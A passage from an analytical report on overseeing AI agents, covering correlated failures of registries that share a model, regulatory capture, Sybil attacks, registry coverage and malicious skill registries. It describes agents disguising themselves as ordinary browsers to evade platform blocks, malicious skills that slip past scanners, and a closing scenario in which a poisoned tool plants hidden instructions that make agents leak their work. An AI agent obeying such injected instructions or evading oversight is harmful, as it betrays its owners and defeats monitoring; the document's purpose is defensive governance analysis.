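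All the delegates might be better off if every group stopped at seven, but no single delegate has a reason to turn down a cheaper place. An agreement among the centres or a rule from outside would have to limit the size of groups. In either case, exit would depend on a shared rule that it does not create.

### Many centres that run the same model

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish the number of centres from the diversity of their behaviour. Twenty registries with separate owners, budgets and legal duties could still behave much alike if they all use the same language model to decide which agents to suspend. They cite earlier work which found that language models tend to repeat themselves, and that different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. Answering questions is a different task from governing a group, so this is a reason for concern more than a finding about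 registries.

Such similarity would undermine the argument from redundancy in particular. In the earlier example, where three bodies each miss 10 per cent of harmful agents, only 0.1 per cent get past all three if their mistakes are independent. If half of each body's misses instead come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5 per cent get past them all, 50 times as many. An attacker could make this worse by searching for a message that fools the shared model and then using it everywhere.

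Similarity between the centres' models would also weaken the other two arguments. Registries whose models make the same choices are not trying out different rules, even if their written policies differ. A member who leaves one centre because of how its model behaves gains little by moving to another that uses the same model.

The simulations do not show how serious this problem is. Sol and Luna made the same choice about exploitation in 65.7 per cent of situations, compared with about 53 per cent if their decisions had been unrelated. So two models from one company agreed more often than chance would predict, but still differed in about a third of situations. The study did not establish whether two centres that both run Luna make the same mistakes, which matters more for registries that share a model. Replaying the same situations with a second copy of Luna would be an inexpensive way to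 start finding out.

Requiring registries to use different models would also force some of them to use a worse one. If one model catches 99 per cent of fraudulent agents and the next best catches 80, most registries will want the first. The weaker model could still be useful as a second reviewer for decisions that need one, as long as it catches some of what the stronger one misses.

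## Capture: who ends up controlling the overseer

Whoever can halt agents, write their rules or rank their reputations is worth influencing. Capture happens when an overseer comes under the control of those it oversees, or of another interested party, and works against the interest it exists to serve. A marketplace monitor that ignores every complaint about the biggest seller may be captured, but it may also be short of staff, or the complaints may be false.

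### What counts as proof

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for companies that they cannot easily do for themselves, such as pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. He thought industries tend to get the rules they want because a few companies each gain a lot while the people who pay each lose little. Suppose a rule costs a million shoppers $12 a year each and passes the money to ten sellers. Each seller gains $1.2 million a year, enough to employ several lobbyists, while a shopper who spent a week opposing the rule would lose more than $12.

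This explains why capture is likely, but it doesn't show when capture has happened, because almost every rule benefits some company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest is, in terms others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry tried to cause the shift and plausibly succeeded.

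Suppose an agent registry raises its fee for checking an owner's identity from 10 to 1,000, and most small owners leave. Whether the increase is capture depends on how it came about.

| How the fee came to rise | Is it capture? |
|---|---|
| The registry asked large marketplaces what a check costs, because nobody else knew | No, if the registry would also have listened to contrary evidence |
| The marketplaces argued publicly for a higher fee | No, this is lobbying, as long as the registry could have refused |
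| The registry misread its own accounts | No, this is an error, and the registry should lower the fee once somebody points it out |
| The marketplaces threatened to stop funding the registry unless the fee kept small rivals out | Yes, if the threat is why the fee rose |

Many accusations of capture don't establish intent. American power companies vote on their own reliability standards, and the long delay before a binding rule on extreme cold saved some of them money. Either capture or slow drafting could explain that delay. To show capture, an accuser would need evidence that the companies worked to cause it.

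Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. A registry that favours its biggest customers but removes most fraudulent agents may be worth repairing rather than closing.

### A regulator that borrows its engineers

A regulator of AI agents would need people who understand the latest models, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. Aviation has a similar problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs, lets selected employees of a manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf, and the manufacturer pays their salaries. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending this practice would take roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

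By then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know this. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Boeing had a reason to keep training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions.

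A House of Representatives committee investigated and published its final report in 2020. The committee had obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure. It also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for instance over how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

The deception shows that the FAA depended on Boeing for information, but a company that fully controlled its regulator would have little need to deceive it. The disputes with specialists are better evidence of capture, although a manager can have good reasons to overrule an engineer. Delegation also had defenders. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the certification system sound. Congress kept delegation later that year, but gave the FAA more say over who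 acts on its behalf and banned manufacturers from interfering with those people's work.

A regulator can rely on borrowed experts more safely if it can repeat some of their work. If it repeats the tests behind a random tenth of the reports it receives, a company that falsifies one report has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection, but a company that falsifies twenty has only a 12 per cent chance. Repeating a tenth of the tests takes far fewer staff than repeating them all, but it would not reveal a danger that neither the company nor the regulator thought to test for.

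### A platform that competes with the agents it polices

A platform knows its own market well, but it may also compete with the agents it oversees. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon has developed shopping assistants too. Amazon's advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, and Comet does not display the sponsored products that bring in this money.

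In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) argued that agents must identify themselves so that Amazon can monitor them and restrict those that put customers at risk. Perplexity's agent Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome. When Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity within 24 hours released a version that evaded the block. Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet with a single click, and complained that Comet might miss the best price or the chance to add a product to an existing delivery.

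Perplexity replied in a post that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It argued on appeal that Amazon's ban aims to stifle AI rivals (Law360, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*). It also denied that its agent had done Amazon any real harm. Amazon answered that agents' visits force it to filter out fraudulent ad views before charging advertisers (EMARKETER, *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*).

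In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using its Comet browser to shop on Amazon while the case continued, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the federal anti-hacking law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. Perplexity's servers analyse screenshots and send instructions to the user's browser, but only the browser contacts Amazon's computers. The court therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. On 10 September it rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

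The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray point out that a differently built agent might get a different result, and that Amazon can still enforce its terms of use as a contract. Amazon has since relied on those terms. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

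None of this proves capture. Amazon can fairly answer that it runs a shop and betrays nobody by turning away a rival's agent. But if other people started to rely on Amazon's decisions to judge which agents are safe, Amazon would be acting as an overseer, and its advertising business would be an interested party with control over that overseer.

The dispute also shows how commercial exclusion can undermine identification. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to respect its decision on whether to let them in. It compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's choice not to take part. But if agents that identify themselves get blocked, their developers have a strong reason to disguise them, and Amazon then can't monitor them properly. A better rule might require agents to identify themselves and large platforms to give a safety reason, open to outside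 review, for each exclusion.

One could check Amazon's motives with an agent that identifies itself, stores no passwords and passes an independent security test. If Amazon still refused it while letting its own assistant do the same tasks, its safety explanation would look weak.

### Standards bodies and the companies that build them

An independent registry would avoid Amazon's conflict of interest, but somebody still has to design and fund it. The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification that gives agents names based on internet domain names. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, originally developed it, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Backs Open DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*. The draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) has five authors, one from GoDaddy, one from Cisco, one from DistributedApps.ai and two from OWASP, a non-profit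 security organisation.

*GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation* describes the specification as advancing under the auspices of the Internet Engineering Task Force. This makes it sound more official than it is, because the April 2026 draft is an independent submission, which does not need the task force's consensus.

In June 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced plans to launch ANS as an open standard and called it "trusted identity" infrastructure (Linux Foundation, 2026). It took on the project in November with the support of eleven organisations, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The backers include Cisco, Cloudflare, Salesforce and Infoblox.

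A technical steering committee now guides the Agent Name Service (ANS) project and settles escalated decisions, while separate maintainers review code changes, according to the project's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. The Linux Foundation's standard charter gives the first votes on such a committee to the people who can approve code changes. A company can therefore gain votes by assigning engineers to a project, without paying for a seat. GoDaddy is a "significant contributor" to the ANS code, according to TechIntelPro's *Infoblox and GoDaddy Support Open Standards for AI Agent Discovery*. The number of committee members and maintainers it employs would indicate its influence.

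GoDaddy may sell more domain names if every agent needs one. But owners can use names they already have, and building on a naming system that already works worldwide makes engineering sense. A company that founds a standard to suit its business has not captured anything. It would be more worrying if the committee rejected an equally secure kind of name that needs no domain, with companies that sell domain services casting the deciding votes.

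The Agentic AI Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation, works differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Block founded it in December 2025, and it hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect agents to tools. Members pay for different tiers. The foundation announced 43 new members in one quarter, including GoDaddy, Stripe, F5 and TRON at the Gold level. It tells new members that they can "directly shape emerging standards".

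Membership buys less influence than this suggests. The governing board, where the largest funders sit, decides on budgets and new projects, but each project controls its own technical direction. When Anthropic handed over MCP, the protocol's maintainers stayed in place, and the lead maintainer, an Anthropic employee, could veto changes. This makes it harder for a company to buy influence over MCP, but leaves other companies exposed to Anthropic's influence over the protocol.

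Both projects publish their code, so dissatisfied members can copy it and start a rival version. The threat of a split is weaker for a naming system than for most software, because a name is useful only if others look it up in the same place.

### Shopping for a lenient overseer

Several overlapping bodies can also be captured, and a dominant company may not need full control of any of them, because it can join them all. Cloudflare backs ANS, was a top-tier member of the Agentic AI Foundation at its launch, and develops its own identity scheme, Web Bot Auth. Its involvement in all three may only reflect expertise, but it means that the number of bodies overstates their independence.

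An owner can also choose the most lenient overseer, which lawyers call forum shopping. American lenders could once do this. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which made the Office of Thrift Supervision its main regulator. That office was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and a single bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue, according to a Senate investigation. Depending on a few large customers gave the office a clear reason to be lenient. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. Banks under stricter regulators failed too, so the office's leniency was at most one cause of the collapse.

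Owners of AI agents can currently choose among many ways to identify them. Edwards (2026), who runs two companies in this field, finds in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* that protocols for communication and tool access have largely converged, while identity has no clear winner. Web Bot Auth leads on downloads, but it establishes only which agent is making a request, not whom the agent acts for or what that person authorised. Its popularity could just mean that it is easy to use. But if marketplaces accept any recognised form of identification, an owner with something to hide will prefer one that doesn't identify the owner.

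### When agents shape the records about themselves

The companies in these examples influence an overseer through its staff, funding or votes, but AI agents might do so just by using the system. Reid and colleagues call this substrate capture. The substrate is the environment that agents share, including its registries, marketplaces and reputation systems. A few agents gain disproportionate influence over it, which further strengthens their position.

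Reputation is a simple example. Suppose two coffee roasters' agents are equally good, but one has six favourable reviews and the other has four. Each new buyer picks an agent at random, with probability proportional to its number of reviews, and then adds a favourable review. On average, the first agent's share of the reviews stays at 60 per cent, however many orders the two fill. If buyers always choose the agent with more reviews, the second never gets another order or a chance to show that it is just as good.

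Money could work in a similar way. Reid and colleagues cite experimental evidence that more capable agents get better results when they negotiate with other agents. Their owners could spend the profits on more computing power, which would make the agents more capable still. The rest of this feedback loop is extrapolation, and nobody has yet observed substrate capture at scale.

Substrate capture can also happen without anyone intending it, so it can fail Carpenter and Moss's third test while doing much the same damage. An investigator who looks for a guilty company may find none, so it makes more sense to change how the system works, for example by letting old reviews expire or sending some buyers to agents with few reviews.

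Agents also increasingly write the infrastructure they use. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, cited by Reid and colleagues, found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of MCP tool servers in early 2025 and 62 per cent a year later. This gives agents more opportunities to skew a product comparison or collect data that passes through a tool, though it isn't capture in itself, since an agent can write a good tool.

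### One owner that looks like a crowd

An owner could mount a Sybil attack by registering four agents and having three of them report good experiences with the fourth. A buyer who checks the fourth agent's reputation would then see three good reports that all came from its owner.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shows how unreliable a count of agents can be. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind its more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per owner. One researcher, Gal Nagli, reported that a single agent had registered 500,000 accounts, because the site did not limit registrations. The average doesn't show how many owners meant to deceive anyone, since owning many agents is harmless if everyone can see that they have the same owner. But a poll of Moltbook's agents would reveal very little about what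 their owners think.

Suppose 1,000 honest owners each run one agent, and every agent gets one vote on the rules. A dishonest owner can outvote them with 1,001 agents. If registration is free, this costs nothing. At 10 per registration it costs about 10,000, which a large company might pay for a favourable rule. If votes were proportional to the fees each owner pays, fake identities would be useless, because splitting one payment among 1,001 agents adds no votes, but the biggest payers would control the rules.

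Giving each owner one vote avoids both problems, but someone then has to check who the owners are. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one basic credential and tying every agent to the person behind it. Whoever issues the credentials would become the obvious target for capture, since a corrupt issuer could invent voters or turn real ones away. Protecting a polycentric arrangement against Sybil attacks therefore makes it depend on a shared identity service that its members might otherwise prefer to avoid.

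An attacker may not need a majority if agents debate before they decide. Reid and colleagues cite research in which a single persuasive adversary reduced the accuracy of a group of agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. They also find that language models tend to give praise too much weight when summarising what agents report about one another. No reputation system in use resists both this bias and Sybil attacks. A registry that lets a panel of agents decide on suspensions should at least have each agent record its judgement before it sees the others'.

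### Are several centres harder to capture?

People who favour dispersed authority often argue that an interested party can capture one body but not five. Whether this is right depends on how many of the five the party needs to control. Suppose the party has a 10 per cent chance of controlling each body, whatever its size, independently of the others.

| What the interested party needs | Example | Chance of success |
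|---|---|---|
| The only authority | Any decision under a single authority | 10% |
| All five centres | Suppress a warning that any centre can publish | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | Change a rule that needs a majority | 0.9% |
| Any one of the five | Register a fraudulent agent that the other four must accept | 41% |

Dividing authority among five centres makes warnings much harder to suppress, but it also makes it much easier to get a fraudulent agent accepted. The centres can reduce that risk if each may reject the others' registrations as long as it gives a reason, although honest owners may then have to satisfy all five sets of checks.

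These figures also assume that the centres are independent. If all five rely on one funder, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this funder can dictate to them, the chance of losing all five is at least 5 per cent, about 5,000 times the figure in the table. The catalogue of software flaws had this weakness, because its hundreds of issuers depended on one contract. Small centres may also be easier to capture, since a registry with three employees could lose most of its income if a single marketplace left.

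Capture is also less likely where someone with opposing interests can fight back. Perplexity could afford to appeal against Amazon, and it had outside support. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. A café whose agent loses its place in a marketplace may have no such help. And if sellers run all five centres, the centres may disagree on many things but still favour high prices.

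People can only oppose capture if they can see it. Rival centres have some advantage here because each has a reason to expose the others' failures, whereas a central authority has no rivals. But five small bodies also produce more records to follow than one, and journalists who would cover a national regulator may never read any of them.

The claim seems right about suppressing warnings if the centres have separate funders and at least one has members who want the warning published. But it seems wrong about admitting bad agents, unless the centres can refuse one another's registrations.

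### Which remedies help

People have proposed several remedies for capture, and each has a weakness.

| Remedy | What it could mean for AI agents | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separated powers | The registry that suspends an agent does not hear the appeal | Both bodies depend on the same funder |
| Audit | Outsiders repeat some of the tests | The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor |
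| Term limits | Committee seats change hands every few years | New members depend on large companies' staff for advice |
| Open records | Registries publish suspensions, reasons, votes and voters' employers | Nobody reads them, or they teach attackers how to avoid detection |
| A right to leave | Owners can move an agent's record to another marketplace | Members gain from the capture, or nobody misses those who leave |

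An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on auditing. Factories there hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and their factories went on to pollute less. A similar pool would suit tests of AI agents well, though someone would have to run it and make the agents' owners pay into it.

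The evidence for term limits is weaker. They keep committee members from building up personal power, but they also send them back to the job market, where the companies they oversaw may be hiring. One study found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later employed them. Yet a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had been tougher, perhaps to show off their skill. Requiring officials to wait before joining a company they oversaw addresses this conflict of interest more directly, but makes it harder to recruit experts.

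Keeping records open takes few resources and makes the other remedies work better. An appeal body needs the reasons for a suspension, an auditor needs the original results, and an owner choosing a marketplace needs to know how it treated earlier members. Registries can delay publishing details of how they caught an agent so they don't help the next attacker.

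## Coverage: which agents and failures each arrangement leaves out

An overseer that nobody has captured can still miss most failures. Coverage is the share of agents, interactions and failure types for which at least one body has both the information and the power to act. A registry that records who owns an agent but cannot suspend it does not cover halting that agent. A payment company that could refuse to process a cartel's sales does not cover collusion if every sale looks normal.

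An ecosystem has no single coverage figure. A marketplace might identify nearly all of its agents and monitor half of them, but cover none of them for a failure that starts in another marketplace.

### Why membership overstates coverage

A registry can easily count the agents it lists, but many tasks require both parties to an interaction to be registered. An arbitrator deciding who pays for the missing coffee needs to find both the roaster and the café chain. If a share *p* of agents is registered and pairs form at random, both parties are registered in *p*² of interactions, or 64 per cent when 80 per cent of agents are registered. At the same rate, if a failure involves ten agents chosen at random, the chance that all ten are registered is about 11 per cent.

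Some of the registry's jobs require only one agent in a pair to be registered. At least one agent is registered in 96 per cent of pairs, and a registered agent that receives a warning can refuse the deal. The registry can therefore do much more to prevent a bad deal than to settle a dispute afterwards.

Coverage is harder to calculate when there are several schemes. In the table, two schemes each include 60 per cent of agents, and membership in one is independent of membership in the other.

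| Who belongs | Pairs in which both sides are covered |
|---|---|
| One scheme with 80% of agents | 64% |
| Two schemes with 60% each, which ignore each other | 59% |
| The same two schemes, which recognise each other's members | 71% |

If the schemes don't recognise each other's members, a pair of agents is covered only when both belong to the same scheme. Each scheme includes both agents in 36 per cent of pairs, and 13 per cent of pairs share both schemes, so 59 per cent are covered (36 + 36 − 13). With recognition, each agent only has to belong to one of the schemes. Since 84 per cent of agents do, 71 per cent of pairs are covered. Recognition therefore raises coverage by 12 percentage points without adding any members, but each scheme then also depends on how carefully the other checks its members.

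Real agents don't pair at random. If registered agents conduct 90 per cent of their dealings with one another, a scheme that registers 80 per cent of agents covers both sides of 72 per cent of interactions, compared with 64 per cent under random pairing.

The membership rate overstates a registry's coverage because dishonest owners choose to stay outside. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 agents are dishonest, and that 800 agents are registered, including only five of the dishonest ones. Membership is 80 per cent, but the registry covers only 10 per cent of the dishonest agents, which are the ones it most needs to cover.

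Even so, this registry is useful. Dishonest agents make up less than 1 per cent of its members but more than a fifth of the agents outside it. A marketplace that turned away all unregistered agents would avoid nine-tenths of the dishonest ones but also reject 155 honest ones. Once marketplaces do this, though, dishonest owners have a good reason to register, and coverage then depends on what the registry checks.

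Nobody can calculate *p* for the real world, because nobody knows how many agents there are. Even the add-on skills that agents use are hard to count. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that in January 2026 no company that sells agents kept a central registry of all the skills in use. Its dataset of 98,380 skills came from two community websites, so it left out skills that people had shared privately or that companies had built for their own use.

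### What the existing schemes check

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is one of the more developed naming schemes, although its website describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. According to Courtney and colleagues, an owner registers an agent by first proving that it controls an internet domain, for example by adding a code to the domain's records. A registration authority then issues a certificate for that version of the agent and records the event in a public log, where nobody can alter it later. An owner that changes the agent's software has to register a new version.

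The draft opens with a company's payment agent that is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has set up a convincing fake of the supplier's agent on a similar-looking domain. The minimum registration would not stop this on its own, because the attacker controls that domain and could register an agent there. A legal entity identifier would help more, since it identifies a company whichever domain it uses, but in ANS it is optional and including one only raises the agent's identity score.

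The *ARD Specification* (Agentic Resource Discovery; Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes that publishers describe their tools, skills and agents on their own domains, and that search services index the descriptions. An agent could then find and use a tool that nobody had installed for it, much as people find web pages. The specification was still a proposal in August 2026. Installation is one of the few times a person might look at a tool, so removing this step makes the checks behind the search results more important.

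NIST, the American standards agency, has focused on agents inside companies. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it was still asking how a company might identify them. It published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on its blog in October. NIST's guidance, which is sensible but voluntary, is that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

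Payment networks have gone furthest in practice. With Mastercard's scheme, the shop, the shop's bank and the shopper's bank can all tell that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase, according to Reid and colleagues. Visa and Stripe launched similar services at about the same time. Unlike a new registry, these schemes can rely on the shopper's bank already knowing who the shopper is. But they only cover interactions that end in a payment through the network, which leaves out agents that only exchange data and negotiations that fail before anyone pays.

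### Rules that bind owners

The binding rules in force do not cover most trade between agents. Courtney and colleagues take Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as a sign that verifiable identity will become mandatory. The article requires AI systems that interact with people to disclose what they are. The inference seems a stretch, because telling someone that they are talking to a machine does not establish which company is responsible for it. And when the café chain's agent orders from the roaster's agent, no person is there to receive the disclosure.

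China has shown how much leverage a regulator can have. In April 2026 its internet regulator issued rules on AI services that imitate people for sustained emotional interaction. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen would disable custom agents as the rules took effect on 15 July. Qwen planned to withdraw its humanlike and user-created agents five days early, and then its broader agent functions. That looks like more than the rules required, although Doubao attributed its decision to product adjustments. But *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that the rules leave out customer service bots and workplace assistants. Those are the agents most likely to trade with other companies' agents.

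Other Chinese measures come closer to covering agents that trade. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national standard from June for connecting agents, which includes a unified identity system. Many Chinese national standards are only recommendations, so this one may not require every agent to have a card. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a "self-discipline" convention, which calls for ways to verify agents and shared infrastructure to connect them. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) notes that a research institute under a government ministry led the effort. State leadership may attract more members than a purely private agreement would, but joining is still optional.

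### A name does not show how an agent behaves

Even if both agents in the coffee order had been registered with ANS, the coffee would not have arrived, because the problem was how they read the record rather than their identities.

Courtney and colleagues describe three layers of trust and say that ANS provides only the first, identity. For the second, outside auditors would attest that the agent's owner is well run. For the third, scoring services would track the agent's behavior using records of its transactions and disputes. The Linux Foundation announced ANS as an answer to problems of "authentication, trust, governance", but the ANS website describes a narrower role, leaving applications to decide what a verified agent may do.

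The version of an agent recorded in ANS is only what its owner declared. ANS includes a monitor that compares the agent's current domain records and description with the registered ones. If they differ, the monitor publishes the finding but cannot revoke the agent's certificate. If an owner replaced the underlying model and left the description unchanged, the monitor might not detect the change.

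Proof of safe behaviour is harder to obtain than proof of identity, and it goes out of date sooner. A single test can show that an agent is able to do something harmful, but no amount of testing can prove that it never will, and tests are even less reliable if its owner has a reason to hide what it can do. Reid and colleagues also describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it might be competing with dozens for the same few reservations. Its identity certificate would still be accurate, but its tests would not have covered how it behaves under that much competition.

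Identity is mainly useful after something goes wrong. A victim can use it to find out whom to hold responsible, and a banned owner has a harder time returning. But it does little to protect the first victim, and it doesn't deter an owner who doesn't expect to be caught or whose agent somebody else has hijacked.

### What got past the skill registries

Skill registries provide the best measurements of what registration lets through. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that tells an agent how to do a task. The agent follows the instructions with whatever access its owner has given it, so a malicious skill may be able to read the owner's files and passwords.

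ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw agents, had very little protection at first, and in early 2026 anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the 1,184 malicious skills attackers planted there came from just twelve accounts, with 677 from a single account. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that attackers republished the same malicious skill under new names or authors. Verified identities would have helped on ClawHub, because banning twelve known owners is much easier than chasing new accounts.

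ClawHub then added automatic scanners. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that users were doing little checking themselves. The registry grew from 33,399 to 65,175 skills in 91 days, and 78 per cent had no stars or comments in June. Yet 85 per cent of the readable skills contained text suggesting that they used sensitive abilities, such as accessing the network or running commands.

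Xiong and Zhang found that the three scanners on ClawHub gave conflicting results for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. They then had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Individual scanners had flagged between 22 and 61 per cent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates for the whole registry may differ.

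Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, explain much of the disagreement. They work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. VirusTotal runs antivirus programs on the files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. (An AI model made nearly all of those judgements, so they are not certain either.)

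Requiring two out of three overseers to agree before stopping an agent makes sense only if they look for the same thing. Among the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82 per cent were flagged by only one, so a two-out-of-three rule would dismiss all of those warnings. Many of them do deserve to be dismissed, because SkillSpector's flags often mean only that a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong.

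*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners. The best one that registries use missed 4.9 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8 per cent of harmless ones. These results look much better than Xiong and Zhang's, but the test may have been easier, because researchers had built nearly three-quarters of its malicious skills as clear attacks, while Xiong and Zhang's reviewers also flagged skills that merely raised a concern.

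Malicious skills are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. This scanner would catch 95 of them but also flag 1,762 harmless skills, so only about 5 per cent of the flagged skills would be malicious. A registry that removed everything its scanner flagged would lose many honest authors. ClawHub labelled 25,504 of its 67,453 skills "suspicious" in May, which is more than a third of the catalogue, and a warning that common gives users very little information.

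The results also depend on the language model inside the scanner. On one set of skills, Tencent's scanner scored 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another, on a scale where 1 means it caught every malicious skill without a false alarm. Two registries that use the same scanner with different models could therefore have very different coverage.

Yang and colleagues list two registries with no scanner, including SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files. Checks at entry also miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 across seven registries, 262 of them in the three that claimed to run security checks. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show that checking is useless. ClawHub may simply attract more attackers.

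Counts of malicious skills are uncertain. Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 skills found in the wild that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, and could confirm malicious intent in only 95. The others were harmless, risky by accident or impossible to judge.

Scanning a skill at publication can also miss harm that arrives later. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. One posed as a financial adviser and fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's website each time an agent used it. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

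Another of the five skills provides one of the few documented cases of agents causing harm together. It made agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator could buy first at the lowest price, and outsiders might then mistake the agents' coordinated buying for real demand. A scanner that checks one skill at a time is poorly suited to finding this scheme, because much of the harm depends on how many agents take part and falls on people who never installed the skill.

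### How often agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents themselves instead of their add-ons, documenting 30 widely used ones as they were at the end of 2025. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a website could verify their source.

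If the 30 agents had equal traffic and interacted at random, about 5 per cent of interactions would be between two agents with published identifiers. The real figure could be much higher, since a few popular agents probably account for most of the traffic.

Information about behaviour was even scarcer. The index has eight safety questions for each agent, and there was no public information for 135 of the 240 answers. It records no information about outside testing for 23 of the agents, and no documented way to stop four agents that act on their own.

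Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the agents, so a company may do more than it publishes. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments about only four of the 30 agents. Some companies have surely improved since then. The index also leaves out small and self-hosted agents, which may well be worse. The missing information is a gap in coverage, because regulators and buyers who rely on public records cannot act on what those records leave out.

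### A poisoned tool at forty firms

Suppose agents at forty firms in several countries look up coffee prices with a tool from a public registry. A volunteer runs the tool on a server and does not know who uses it. An attacker breaks into the volunteer's account and changes the tool. It still returns the right prices, but each answer now contains a hidden instruction to send a copy of the agent's current work to an outside address. The café chain's agent follows the instruction and also includes the answer, with the instruction in it, in a message to the roaster's agent, which has never used the tool.

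Reid and colleagues describe a similar attack that reaches dozens of organisations within hours. Their version is hypothetical, but they cite experiments in which poisoned tool descriptions worked well against agents. The incident starts with an attack rather than an interaction failure, but it spreads because each agent uses the tool and passes on what it learns, as its owner wanted.

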